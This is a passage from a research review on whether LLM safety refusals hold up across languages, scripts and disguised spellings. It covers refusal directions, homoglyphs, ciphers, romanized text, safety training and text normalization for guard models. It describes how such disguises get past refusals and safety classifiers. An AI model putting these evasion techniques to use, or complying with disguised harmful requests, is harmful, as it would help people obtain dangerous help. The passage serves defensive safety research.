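| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 15.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 60.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 41.5 |

Such a large improvement from so few examples suggests that the models already had some representation of harm in these languages. The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled a harmful request harmless in 94 percent of them. In Qwen, the classifier had detected the harm in 68 percent of them, but the model still answered after the method added the direction. A low score along one direction therefore does not explain all the failures.

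The high AUCs may also overstate how well the models recognized harm. The requests come from an extended version of PolyRefuse, which takes its harmful requests from attack benchmarks and its harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions. The two groups therefore differ in topic as well as in harm, and a direction that only separated questions about weapons from questions about yoga would also get a high AUC. Ifebi and colleagues ruled this out by using matched requests, but they did not test whether their probes worked across languages. A better test would use matched requests and a direction computed from other languages.

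### Does the English direction work in other languages?

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, come closer to that test. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model made for English and Indian languages, using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

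In the middle layers, the harm direction was nearly the same in every language. The cosine between English and the Indian languages was about 0.90, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. But the difference between harmful and harmless requests was about one and a half times as large in English. Aziz and colleagues similarly found a shared direction with a weaker signal outside English.

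When the model refused, its activations changed almost at right angles to the harm direction, and the change was largest in the last layers. Adding the harm direction once had no lasting effect on the output. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had been answering, compared with 4 percent of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13 percent of the harmful ones. The harm signal therefore influences refusal, but through later steps that use other directions.

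The model's handling of the languages may diverge in those later steps. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, mostly in English letters even when the request is in an Indian language. Reasoning in a familiar script evidently does not guarantee a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar late step in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that model does not reason before answering, so they could not check the rest of their account.

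Two other papers question how far the English direction carries over. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They calculated the difference of means separately in each language and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

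In the middle layer they report in detail, the share was below 10 percent in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. For direct translations, the share was negative in six of twelve cases, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones.

This conflicts with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and Swahili in Llama and Qwen2.5 models of about this size. They found that harmful requests scored well above harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues found the reverse for Amharic in both models and for Swahili in Qwen2.5. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the disagreement about Qwen2.5, because one study measured at layer 15 and the other at layer 16. The disagreement could come from the requests, which differed between the studies, or from the direction, which one study pooled from ten languages and the other took from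 English alone. Nobody has applied both methods to the same requests.

Some of the models may have understood too little. Native speakers who read the answers for Oppong and colleagues described the models' grasp of these languages as mostly weak or uneven. Misunderstanding does not explain every case, though, because Oppong and colleagues also found that Mistral gave a fluent and harmful answer in Swahili. They warn that the tokenizers split Amharic into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted.

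The other paper, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* by Anastasiia Ivanova, tests a 2025 claim by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues. They found that a refusal direction from any language in which a model reliably refuses also works in other languages. Ivanova calculated directions from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B and used them to change the model's activations. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with.

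| Language of the request | No change | English direction removed | English direction added | Own direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Belarusian | 25 | 100 | 1 | 96 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 98 | 41 | 72 |
| Tajik | 92 | 99 | 43 | 92 |

The English direction affected refusal in all four languages, though the model already refused few requests in Bashkir and Tajik. The directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik did not work even in those languages. Removing the Bashkir direction reduced compliance with Bashkir requests, when it should have increased it. The model's representations of harmful and harmless requests were so close together in these languages that the difference between their averages may have been mostly noise.

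So the English direction can control refusal in another language even when harmful requests in that language barely activate it. This would explain why Oppong and colleagues measured low retained shares while other researchers could restore refusals by adding a direction. Ivanova also found that Bashkir's direction was at right angles to the English one at layer 30 but aligned with it more closely at layers 35 to 40. Measuring every language at the same layer could miss such a match.

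### How much can one word matter?

Unlike a translation, which changes every word of a request, a misspelling may change only one. How much it weakens refusal depends partly on whether the model refuses in response to the whole request or to particular words.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that a single word can greatly change how often a model refuses a request. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that the models had often answered, and refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In another, they took harmless requests that the models wrongly refused and replaced one word with a milder synonym, and refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rates by at most 2 points.

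Harmful requests showed the same dependence. Using a milder synonym lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, but about a quarter of the requests had no such synonym because the harmful meaning was inseparable from the word. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Harmful requests without alarming words were refused as often as before in one test and 7 points less often in another. Refusal evidently depends mostly on what is requested, but wording can decide borderline cases.

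Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured how far each of 71,583 words moved each model's activations towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved them furthest, while words for a literary style or playful tone moved them away from refusal. The word rankings agreed only moderately between models, but each ranking predicted how its model would respond to words added to new requests.

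All the words were English in standard spelling, so we can only infer how respelling them would change their effect. Suppose a programmer asks how to "kyll" a process. In one of the models, the researchers could predict much of a word's effect from its input embedding, the numbers the model looks up for the word's tokens. "Kyll" will usually have different tokens from "kill", so it might lose some of the alarming effect even if the model understands it. But in the same model, most of the effect arose in the late layers, after the model had read the word. If the model has worked out by then that "kyll" means "kill", the effect might be the same.

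If respelling weakened the effect of alarming words, models would refuse fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, so the harm gap might hardly change. With homoglyphs, however, all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused harmless requests more often. Any weakening of alarming words must therefore have mattered less than the models' reaction to the odd letters and the announcement.

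A direct test would start with harmless requests that contain an alarming word. One version of each request would respell only that word, and another would respell only an unimportant word. If the model could still read both versions and its refusal rate fell more for the first, then the standard spelling of the alarming word helped trigger the refusals.

### A probe that recognized the question

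Zhang and colleagues also examined how homoglyphs affect the harm signal. They trained a probe on activations from plain requests and applied it to the same requests written in homoglyphs. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the models still represented the harm but no longer used it.

Zhang and colleagues later withdrew the result. The probe's training data had included every request in plain spelling, and a model that can read homoglyphs has similar activations for both versions of a request. The probe could therefore have recognized individual requests without detecting harm. When they tested it on requests that were not in its training data, its scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its scores on plain text.

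Even these scores may be too high, because the harmful requests were longer on average and length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.65. The lower scores suggest that homoglyphs may weaken the harm signal itself, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, because they had only 100 requests of each kind and did not test whether changing the signal would change refusal. It is still unknown whether models lack the harm signal when spelling is altered, or have it but do not use it.

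## Does training make safety carry over to spellings it has not seen?

Developers can try to fix failed refusals without knowing exactly what goes wrong inside the model. The simplest approach is to improve safety training in general and hope the improvement carries over to unusual spellings. Developers can also add unusual spellings to the training data. Newer methods teach the model the rules behind its refusals, or reward it for safe answers, so that its behaviour depends less on how a request is written.

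### More training of the ordinary kind

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of general training on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each of three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains it on tasks where a program can check whether the answer is correct, such as maths problems.

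Each copy answered the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, in plain text and in homoglyphs with a sentence announcing the encoding. The table gives refusal rates in percent and harm gaps in percentage points.

| After this stage | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: harm gap | Homoglyphs: harmful | Homoglyphs: harmless | Homoglyphs: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 | 45 | 55 | 99 | 79 | 20 |
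| Preference optimization | 96 | 17 | 79 | 90 | 61 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 | 16 | 80 | 94 | 48 | 46 |

The harm gap rose by 25 points in plain text and by 26 with homoglyphs, so the difference between the two barely changed, from 35 points to 34.

If the training data contained few or no homoglyphs, the rise with homoglyphs shows that safety training can improve a model's behaviour in a form of writing it was not aimed at. However, the unchanged distance from standard spelling shows that the same training did nothing to remove the disadvantage of homoglyphs. The two results need to be read together, because the rise alone would suggest that the problem was on its way to being solved, while the unchanged distance alone would suggest that training had no effect on homoglyphs.

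The improvement does not show up in the usual measure, the refusal rate for disguised harmful requests. That rate fell from 99 to 94 percent, which could be chance. With two other disguises, it fell by 17 and 21 percentage points while the harm gap rose, so anyone looking only at refusals would have concluded that training made the model less safe. Zhang and colleagues do not rely on those two results, because the model often just repeated the disguised text.

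The two rises are similar in total but differ by stage. Preference optimization added 24 points in plain text and only 9 with homoglyphs, while the last stage added 1 and 17. The final gap between plain text and homoglyphs is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 to 48 points, so a moderate change in the gap could have gone unnoticed. Homoglyphs may also explain less of the gap than it seems. In a separate run on the finished model, the announcement accounted for 28 of the 37 points lost, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat that control for the earlier stages.

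Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless requests, whose refusal rate fell by 29 points in plain text and 31 with homoglyphs. Refusal of harmful requests fell slightly in both. Tülu 3's training data includes harmless requests meant to reduce over-refusal. Measures from signal detection theory show less improvement than the harm gap does. With homoglyphs, d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, went from about 1.5 to 1.6, while c went from about −1.6 to −0.8, which means the model became much less ready to refuse. These values are rough, because the initial d′ depends on a single harmful request that the model did not refuse. In plain text, d′ also seems to have stayed about the same, though a refusal rate of 100 percent makes it impossible to calculate exactly. The effect that carried over to homoglyphs may therefore have been mostly a greater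 willingness to answer rather than a better ability to recognize harmful requests.

### Training on the variants

If general training leaves a gap, the obvious remedy is to train on the missing forms. Kabir and colleagues did this for Bangla with BanglaShield, a classifier that labels prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. They collected 10,245 prompts and put each into three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. For example, a safe prompt about how to get help from a seller is "Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?" in Latin letters.

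BanglaShield is built on MuRIL, a model for Indian languages with 237 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its training set contained 7,172 of the prompts in each of the three forms, or 21,516 examples, and another 2,049 prompts were kept for the test. The table shows how often BanglaShield and the existing systems labelled unsafe prompts as safe.

| System | Bangla script (%) | Mixed (%) | Latin letters (%) |
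|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing in other languages made little difference to the existing systems, but PolyGuard and IndicGuard, two multilingual guard models, missed roughly twice as many harmful prompts when Bangla was written in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer in Latin letters, but it flagged more prompts of every kind, including 19.8 percent of safe ones, up from 1.0 percent in Bangla script.

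Kabir and colleagues also trained three versions of the classifier, each on a single form, to test whether training on one form helps with the others. The scores below are macro-F1, an F1 score that weights the four labels equally.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
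| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether safety carries over to a script missing from the safety training, and for this classifier it mostly did not. The version trained on Bangla script scored 48 points lower when the same prompts were written in Latin letters. MuRIL's pretraining had included Indian languages in Latin letters, so the classifier could probably read them to some extent, and the pattern looks like mismatched generalization. But nobody tested how well it could read them. Training on mixed text transferred much better to Bangla script, presumably because more than half of the words in the mixed text were in that script.

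Training on all three forms cut the 48-point loss between the scripts to about 3.5 points, and the score in Bangla script rose slightly.

BanglaShield's lead of 43 to 46 points of macro-F1 over the language models is harder to interpret. The labels come from fixed rules for each source of prompts, which the classifier could learn from thousands of examples, while the language models received only the names of the four labels. The test is also easy in one respect, because 576 of its 698 safe prompts are product complaints that a program turned into questions using templates. A classifier can score well on those by recognizing product complaints. Only the other 122 safe prompts test whether BanglaShield wrongly flags ordinary requests.

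The test also included no new kind of spelling. The same translation model romanized both the training and the test prompts, so their spelling probably varies less than real users' spelling does. The mixed prompts are even odder. In the question about the seller, the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for". Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the altered prompts by hand. Testing the classifier on messages that people had romanized themselves would show how much of the improvement carries over to real users' spelling.

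Collecting labelled examples for every form takes a lot of work, although a program can produce some of them. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) proposes a less laborious method for languages, which adds a term to the training objective to make a model's internal representations of different languages more similar. The same idea could apply to spellings, where a program can generate matching pairs of standard and unusual spellings without a translator. It would be most useful if a weakened internal harm signal causes the failures.

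### How many ciphers are enough?

Developers cannot train a model on every substitution cipher, because the 26 letters allow 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, keys. They have to train on some ciphers and hope that the model generalizes to the rest. This is a realistic hope, at least for the model's ability to read them.

In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter network to solve cryptograms, the newspaper puzzles in which each letter stands for another. The network received enciphered quotations and had to produce the original text without the key. Shen and Smith varied the number of keys in the training data from 10 to 10,000 but kept the number of training examples the same. They tested each network on quotations enciphered with random keys, which were almost certainly not in its training data.

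The network solved the new ciphers almost perfectly when trained on 1,500 keys, but not when trained on 1,000. So fewer than one in 10²³ of the possible keys were enough for it to learn a general method. Probes of its layers suggest that the method resembles a human solver's, with early layers relying more on letter frequency and later ones working out whole words. The fully trained network got about 1 percent of characters wrong in texts shorter than 128 characters, and almost none in longer ones. Texts under about 30 characters were hard because several solutions can fit them.

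The networks that failed on new keys did very well on their training keys and learned them faster than the network that succeeded. They had probably memorized the keys. With 750 or 1,000 training keys, accuracy on new ciphers was high early in training and then dropped. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests written in cipher, but tests it only on the ciphers used in training, could miss the same failure.

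ALICE does not show that refusal would generalize in the same way, because it was trained to decipher text and never had to decide whether to answer a request. Its training gave feedback on every letter of the original quotation, and English has the same letter frequencies under any key, so one method works for all keys. Training a model when to refuse gives it far less feedback. If most of the enciphered requests in training are harmful, the model can get nearly all of them right by refusing anything that looks like a cipher. If harmless ones are included, it can still memorize how certain dangerous words look in the training keys. Neither habit would make it refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones in a new key.

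The network also had an advantage over a general language model, because Shen and Smith built it to average its representations of every occurrence of a cipher letter, so that it always reads the same letter the same way.

If language models learn to read ciphers this efficiently, that is bad for safety, because a modest number of examples in pretraining could teach a model to read text in practically every key while its safety training covered only a handful. The corresponding experiment for refusal would train copies of a model on harmful and harmless requests in 10, 100, 1,000 and more keys, then measure the harm gap in keys that none of them had seen. It would also need to test whether the models can read the new keys.

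### Teaching the model the rules

A model that learns from examples of refusal has to work out the rule behind them, and it may settle on one that holds only for standard spelling. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. It works in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model (one that writes out its thoughts before answering) to be helpful, without any safety data.
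2. Give the model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy, and collect its reasoning and answers. Then remove the policy from the prompts.
3. Train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and apply it without having the text in front of it.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a second model that can see the policy scoring the answers.

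The method could help with unusual spellings because the model can write out the decoded request in its reasoning before judging it. OpenAI illustrates this with a request in ROT13, the cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably follow in 2023. The user tells o1 not to print the decoded text. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies both the harm and the attempt to trick it, consults the policy and refuses.

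That example would count against mismatched generalization if o1 had never had safety training on ciphers. The announcement does not say whether it had, and one example chosen by the developer cannot show how often the method works. OpenAI also reported strong generalization to situations outside the training data, but the announcement gives no figures for encoded text or other languages. On ordinary tests, o1 did better than GPT-4o at resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

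The models in that comparison are two years old, and later work on other models is less encouraging. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used larger reasoning models to teach six small open models (up to 14 billion parameters) to reason about safety policy. The small models learned the style of reasoning but kept some of their old unsafe behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first received an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. In the models' activations, the unsafe answers were also closer to the original model's representations. Picking the answer furthest from the original model cut the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks, but somewhat reduced general ability.

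That research was not designed to study spelling. But if a model can fall back on its earlier habits when given a harmful request in plain English, a request in an unfamiliar script could plausibly cause this too, and more often.

Reasoning also helps only if it can change the model's decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often stay strongly biased towards their initial decision, even when parts of the reasoning look like real deliberation. With a cipher, the model makes that initial decision before it has written out the decoded text, so if it decides to help, the decoding may come too late. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that training a model to reason about maths or code can even lead it to justify complying instead of refusing, for instance by assuming that the user means well.

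The language of the reasoning may matter too. In BlueDot's small project *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, the safety of a 1.5-billion-parameter model depended on translating the reasoning in the training examples as well as the prompts. The project covered five languages and is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason not to assume that English reasoning about policy works equally well for every language.

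Asking a model to judge requests does little without special training. Kabir and colleagues calculated that if each of their six language models refused every prompt it had itself labelled harmful or severe, harmful help would fall only from 36 to 30 percent in Bangla script and from 34 to 29 percent in Latin letters. The models would still let through most of the prompts they had already misjudged.

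### Rewarding safe answers

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, changes what the model is rewarded for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to refuse makes it depend too much on the apparent intent of a request. For example, the older model o3 fully answered a technical question but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

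The new method keeps the policy reasoning of deliberative alignment but replaces the choice between complying and refusing. The model can answer in full, give general information without dangerous detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. With invented scores, step-by-step instructions might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of well-known methods might get h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7, so the model learns to give the overview.

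Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for prompts with unclear intent and by 10 for malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in the type of safety training. In that pair, safe completion improved safety on the unclear prompts and kept it about the same on malicious ones. Unsafe answers were also less harmful with safe completion. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 15 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 43 percent of o3's.

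None of these experiments tested altered text. Prompts from real users must include many typing errors and some romanized text, but Yuan and colleagues break down their results by the user's intent and the type of harm, and do not report results for these prompts separately.

Training that scores answers may carry over better to unusual spellings, because an answer is usually in ordinary spelling even when the request is not. That is why Llama Guard worked so much better when it checked GPT-4o's output than when it checked the requests. A model that has learned to avoid dangerous content in its answers might do so however the request is written. But the scoring happens only during training, so by the time the model is in use, it must have learned how to handle the input it receives. If it learned to answer cautiously only when requests are in standard spelling, unusual spellings can still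 get unsafe answers. Safety could also fail when a user asks for the answer in cipher.

Safe completion makes it harder to test whether safety carries over. The harm gap counts only refusals, but a model like GPT-5 may respond to a harmful request with a safe overview instead of refusing. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests both in plain text and in romanized Hindi. It answers the other 40 with safe overviews in plain text, but with dangerous detail in romanized Hindi. If it refuses no harmless requests, its harm gap is 60 points in both cases and does not reflect the difference in safety.

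## Can text be normalized before it is checked for harm?

No developer can train a model on every possible spelling, but a program can convert a lot of unusual text to ordinary spelling before a guard model checks it. If the program turns "саfе", which contains three Cyrillic letters, back into "cafe", the guard receives familiar tokens and needs no training on look-alike letters.

People alter text in different ways, so normalizing it takes several steps. The table shows which step recovers "cafe" from each of five written forms, and what that step can damage.

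| Written form | Step that recovers "cafe" | What the step can damage |
|---|---|---|
| ｃａｆｅ, in full-width letters | Unicode compatibility normalization | 2⁵ becomes 25 |
| саfе, with Cyrillic с, а and е | Table of look-alike characters | Russian "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
| c4fe | Reversal of digits for letters | "4 cafes" becomes "a cafes" |
| Y2FmZQ== | Decoding of Base64 | Some ordinary words are also valid Base64 |
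| kafe, in Turkish | Translation by a model | The model can leave out or invent words |

### Full-width letters and Cyrillic letters

Full-width letters are Latin letters drawn wide enough to line up with Chinese and Japanese characters, and they have their own codes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), part of the standard that assigns these codes, defines "ｃ" and "c" as compatibility equivalents, which means they represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently.

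Compatibility normalization replaces variant characters, such as full-width letters, with their plain equivalents. A program breaks each character down as far as the Unicode standard allows, puts any accents in a fixed order, and rejoins letters and accents where a single character exists for the pair. This turns "ｃａｆｅ" into "cafe". It would also convert mathematical bold letters, which Mistral could not read at all in Zhang and colleagues' tests, into ordinary ones.

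The step does not change "саfе", because the Cyrillic с is a different letter and not another version of the Latin c. It also leaves "c4fe" unchanged, because it never alters basic English letters and digits. It keeps accents too, so "café" remains distinct from "cafe".

The Unicode Consortium warns that compatibility normalization "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it can erase differences that matter. For example, it would change a pupil's question about why 2⁵ is 32 into one about why 25 is 32.

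For the Cyrillic letters, a program needs the table of look-alikes in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The program uses it to compute what the standard calls a skeleton. For text that runs from left to right, this takes four steps:

1. Separate accents from their letters.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with the one that represents its shape in the table.
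4. Separate any accents that the replacement has introduced.

Two strings count as look-alikes if they have the same skeleton, as "cafe" and "саfе" do. The method was designed for names, such as a web address that imitates "paypal" with a Cyrillic а. The Unicode Consortium compares a skeleton to a hashcode, a fingerprint for comparing strings, and says it is not intended for display. For instance, the digit 1 always becomes the letter l.

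A guard model needs readable text, but applying the table directly will damage some of it. The damage is worst in text that really is in Cyrillic. So many Cyrillic letters have Latin look-alikes that the Unicode Consortium expects the comparison to flag many legitimate strings. A sensible precaution is to replace letters only in words that mix scripts. The standard includes a test for this, which checks whether all the characters share a script or writing system. It counts Japanese as one writing system, although Japanese combines Chinese characters with two sets of its own. "Саfе" fails the test because of its Latin f, while a Russian word passes and is left unchanged. But "ѕсоре", an imitation of "scope" made entirely of Cyrillic letters, also passes. To catch it, a program would have to check whether the rest of the sentence is in English.

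Removing invisible characters can also change a word's meaning. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible character between two of its letters and "names of" without it. The Unicode standard therefore lists the contexts in which names may keep such characters, mainly where they control how neighbouring letters join. The letters of "cafe" don't join, so a program can safely remove an invisible character from that word.

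The order of the steps also matters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo compared the look-alike table with compatibility normalization while writing software to check usernames. One of the 31 characters is the long s (ſ), a form of s used in early printed books. The table maps it to f because the two look alike, while compatibility normalization turns it into s. A program that used the table first would change "ſame" to "fame". Running compatibility normalization first gives "same" and avoids all 31 conflicts.

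The table also differs from a safety filter in purpose, because it is meant to protect people from being fooled by a name. According to the 2025 version of the standard, collecting data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings was not a goal of the Unicode Consortium at the time. The term presumably refers to strings that get past a filter, whether or not they would fool a human reader. Nobody would mistake "c4fe" for ordinary spelling, but it might still get past a list of banned words.

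### Digits, encodings and translations

Converting digits back to letters requires a guess. In "1 cafe 1atte w1th cream", the first 1 is a number, the second stands for l and the third for i. Each 1 could be read in any of these three ways, so the sentence has 27 possible readings. The look-alike table would match "1atte" with "latte" but would turn "w1th" into "wlth". A dictionary lookup can identify both words, and the rest of the sentence suggests that the first 1 is a quantity. This is the noisy-channel method again, applied to digits instead of old spellings.

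Decoding is exact once the program knows the encoding, but short strings can be ambiguous. The word "cafe" is also valid Base64, which decodes to three bytes that are not readable text, and it is the number 51,966 in hexadecimal. A program should therefore decode anything that might be encoded and keep the original if the result doesn't make sense. It can try all 25 shifts of a Caesar cipher to find that "fdih" is "cafe", although a word this short may have more than one plausible solution. A general substitution cipher has too many keys to try them all.

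*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, tested a scanner that caught instructions written with homoglyphs, invisible characters or full-width letters. It would need an extra decoding step for Base64 and for the percent codes used in web addresses. The tests did not include one encoding inside another. The scanner's false alarms on a varied set of 50 texts came from Hebrew policy documents, program code and numbered tutorials.

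Decoded text can contain look-alikes or another encoding, so the program has to repeat the earlier steps until the text stops changing, with some limit on the number of rounds. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) also recommends treating decoded text as untrusted until it is reclassified. This is design advice, and Schwarz had not yet tested the proposed defences.

Only translation helps with "kafe", because it is an ordinary Turkish word, not a misspelling. Most archaic language also needs translation, since no spelling rule turns the "coffee-house" of 1700 into "cafe". The evidence that translation works is indirect. In Khullar and colleagues' study, converting romanized health messages into native script improved GPT-4o's overall score, but the model caught fewer emergencies when it had to rewrite every message before judging it.

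A model asked to translate a harmful request may refuse, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have done with about a third of the harmful requests it was asked to decode from Caesar cipher. If the program passes that refusal to the guard as though it were the translation, the guard will check only a harmless sentence. The program would have to treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign and make sure that the model translated the request instead of answering it.

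### How well cleaning works

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested text cleaning with a safety classifier for Polish. The classifier gives each text five yes-or-no labels for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The cleaning program replaces Cyrillic and Greek letters that look like Latin ones, removes spaces between the letters of a word, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone.

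They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many labels differed from those for the unaltered prompts.

| Alteration | Labels changed without cleaning (%) | Labels changed with cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits for letters | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Added spaces | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Repeated letters | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Missing accents | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Heavy combination | 12.4 | 7.8 |
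| Average | 8.7 | 3.0 |

Cleaning the text worked perfectly for homoglyphs, which can be mapped back to definite letters, and worst for the heavy combination. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accents, because that requires guessing. For example, "sad" in a Polish text could be the word for orchard or "sąd" (court) with its accent missing. The classifier also already performed well without the accents.

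They warn that the test is a "partly closed loop" because the cleaning program reversed alterations they had made themselves, and the classifier's training already included homoglyphs, digits for letters and missing accents. The result shows that cleaning works on alterations the developers thought of, but not that it would stop someone looking for a way around it.

The test also used only harmful prompts, 520 in all, so its results don't show whether cleaning makes the classifier flag more ordinary messages. This could easily happen, since a rule that shortened every double letter would turn the Polish word "lekki" (light) into "leki" (medicines).

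Tests of historical normalization use words that the system has not seen in training, and a test of a cleaning program should likewise use alterations that its author has not seen. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) runs such a test on a model that chooses from a list of options. It includes a cleaning program that was finished before any results on the new alterations existed, with a digital fingerprint of the code recorded as proof. This program reduced the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9 percent to 23.7 percent, while a program that drew on knowledge of the tricks reduced it to 1.5 percent. The attacks had nothing to do with refusal, but a safety filter tested only on its author's own alterations could similarly appear to work well and then perform poorly on new ones.

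Homoglyphs also confuse programs that try to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), they fooled a detector 41 percent of the time. Compatibility normalization did not change that rate, as one would expect from the Unicode documents, so the researchers added a table of look-alikes.

A longer table is not necessarily better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compares the full Unicode table with a shorter one made by hand. The full table removed 98.0 percent of the substituted characters, and the short one removed 61.8 percent. But the full table did not restore the detectors' accuracy, and it made four of the nine detectors mislabel more human-written texts as AI-generated, even though those texts contained no substitutions. The short table did not have this effect on any detector. A likely reason is that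 the full table also rewrites ordinary characters such as the digit 1.

If a cleaning program restores every letter of a request exactly, the assistant receives the same tokens as in the plain version and should behave the same way. But cleaning the letters does not remove accompanying instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the sentence announcing an encoding caused most of the drop in Llama's harm gap, so perfectly cleaning the homoglyphs would have reversed only a small part of the drop unless the program also removed the announcement.

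### Cleaning the training data

Cleaning a classifier's training data as well as the text it checks can remove useful examples, as Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. They built a detector of AI-written English using RAID, a collection that contains each text in several altered versions. Cleaning made the versions with homoglyphs, invisible characters or extra white space identical to the originals, so the usual removal of duplicates deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4 percent.

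The table shows the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught when it was set to flag 1 percent of human ones.

| Training texts | Test texts not cleaned (%) | Test texts cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 79.5 | 94.5 |
| Not cleaned | 93.8 | 96.6 |

Training on the original texts and cleaning only the texts to be checked worked best. The difference between 94.5 and 96.6 may be chance, because Mady and colleagues trained each version once, and three training runs of one version had differed by up to 10.7 points. The damage from the missing examples is much clearer on uncleaned test texts. A detector trained on cleaned data caught 11 percent of the texts with homoglyphs and 1 percent of those with invisible characters, compared with 86 and 74 percent for one trained on the originals.

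The same would presumably happen to a guard model, since the mechanism does not depend on what the classifier is for. Developers who add Base64 or homoglyphs to their safety data, as HaloGuard's did, would lose most of the benefit if a later step cleaned the data and removed duplicates. The guard would then have no learned defence against a disguise that the cleaning program missed.

### Flagging text that looks odd

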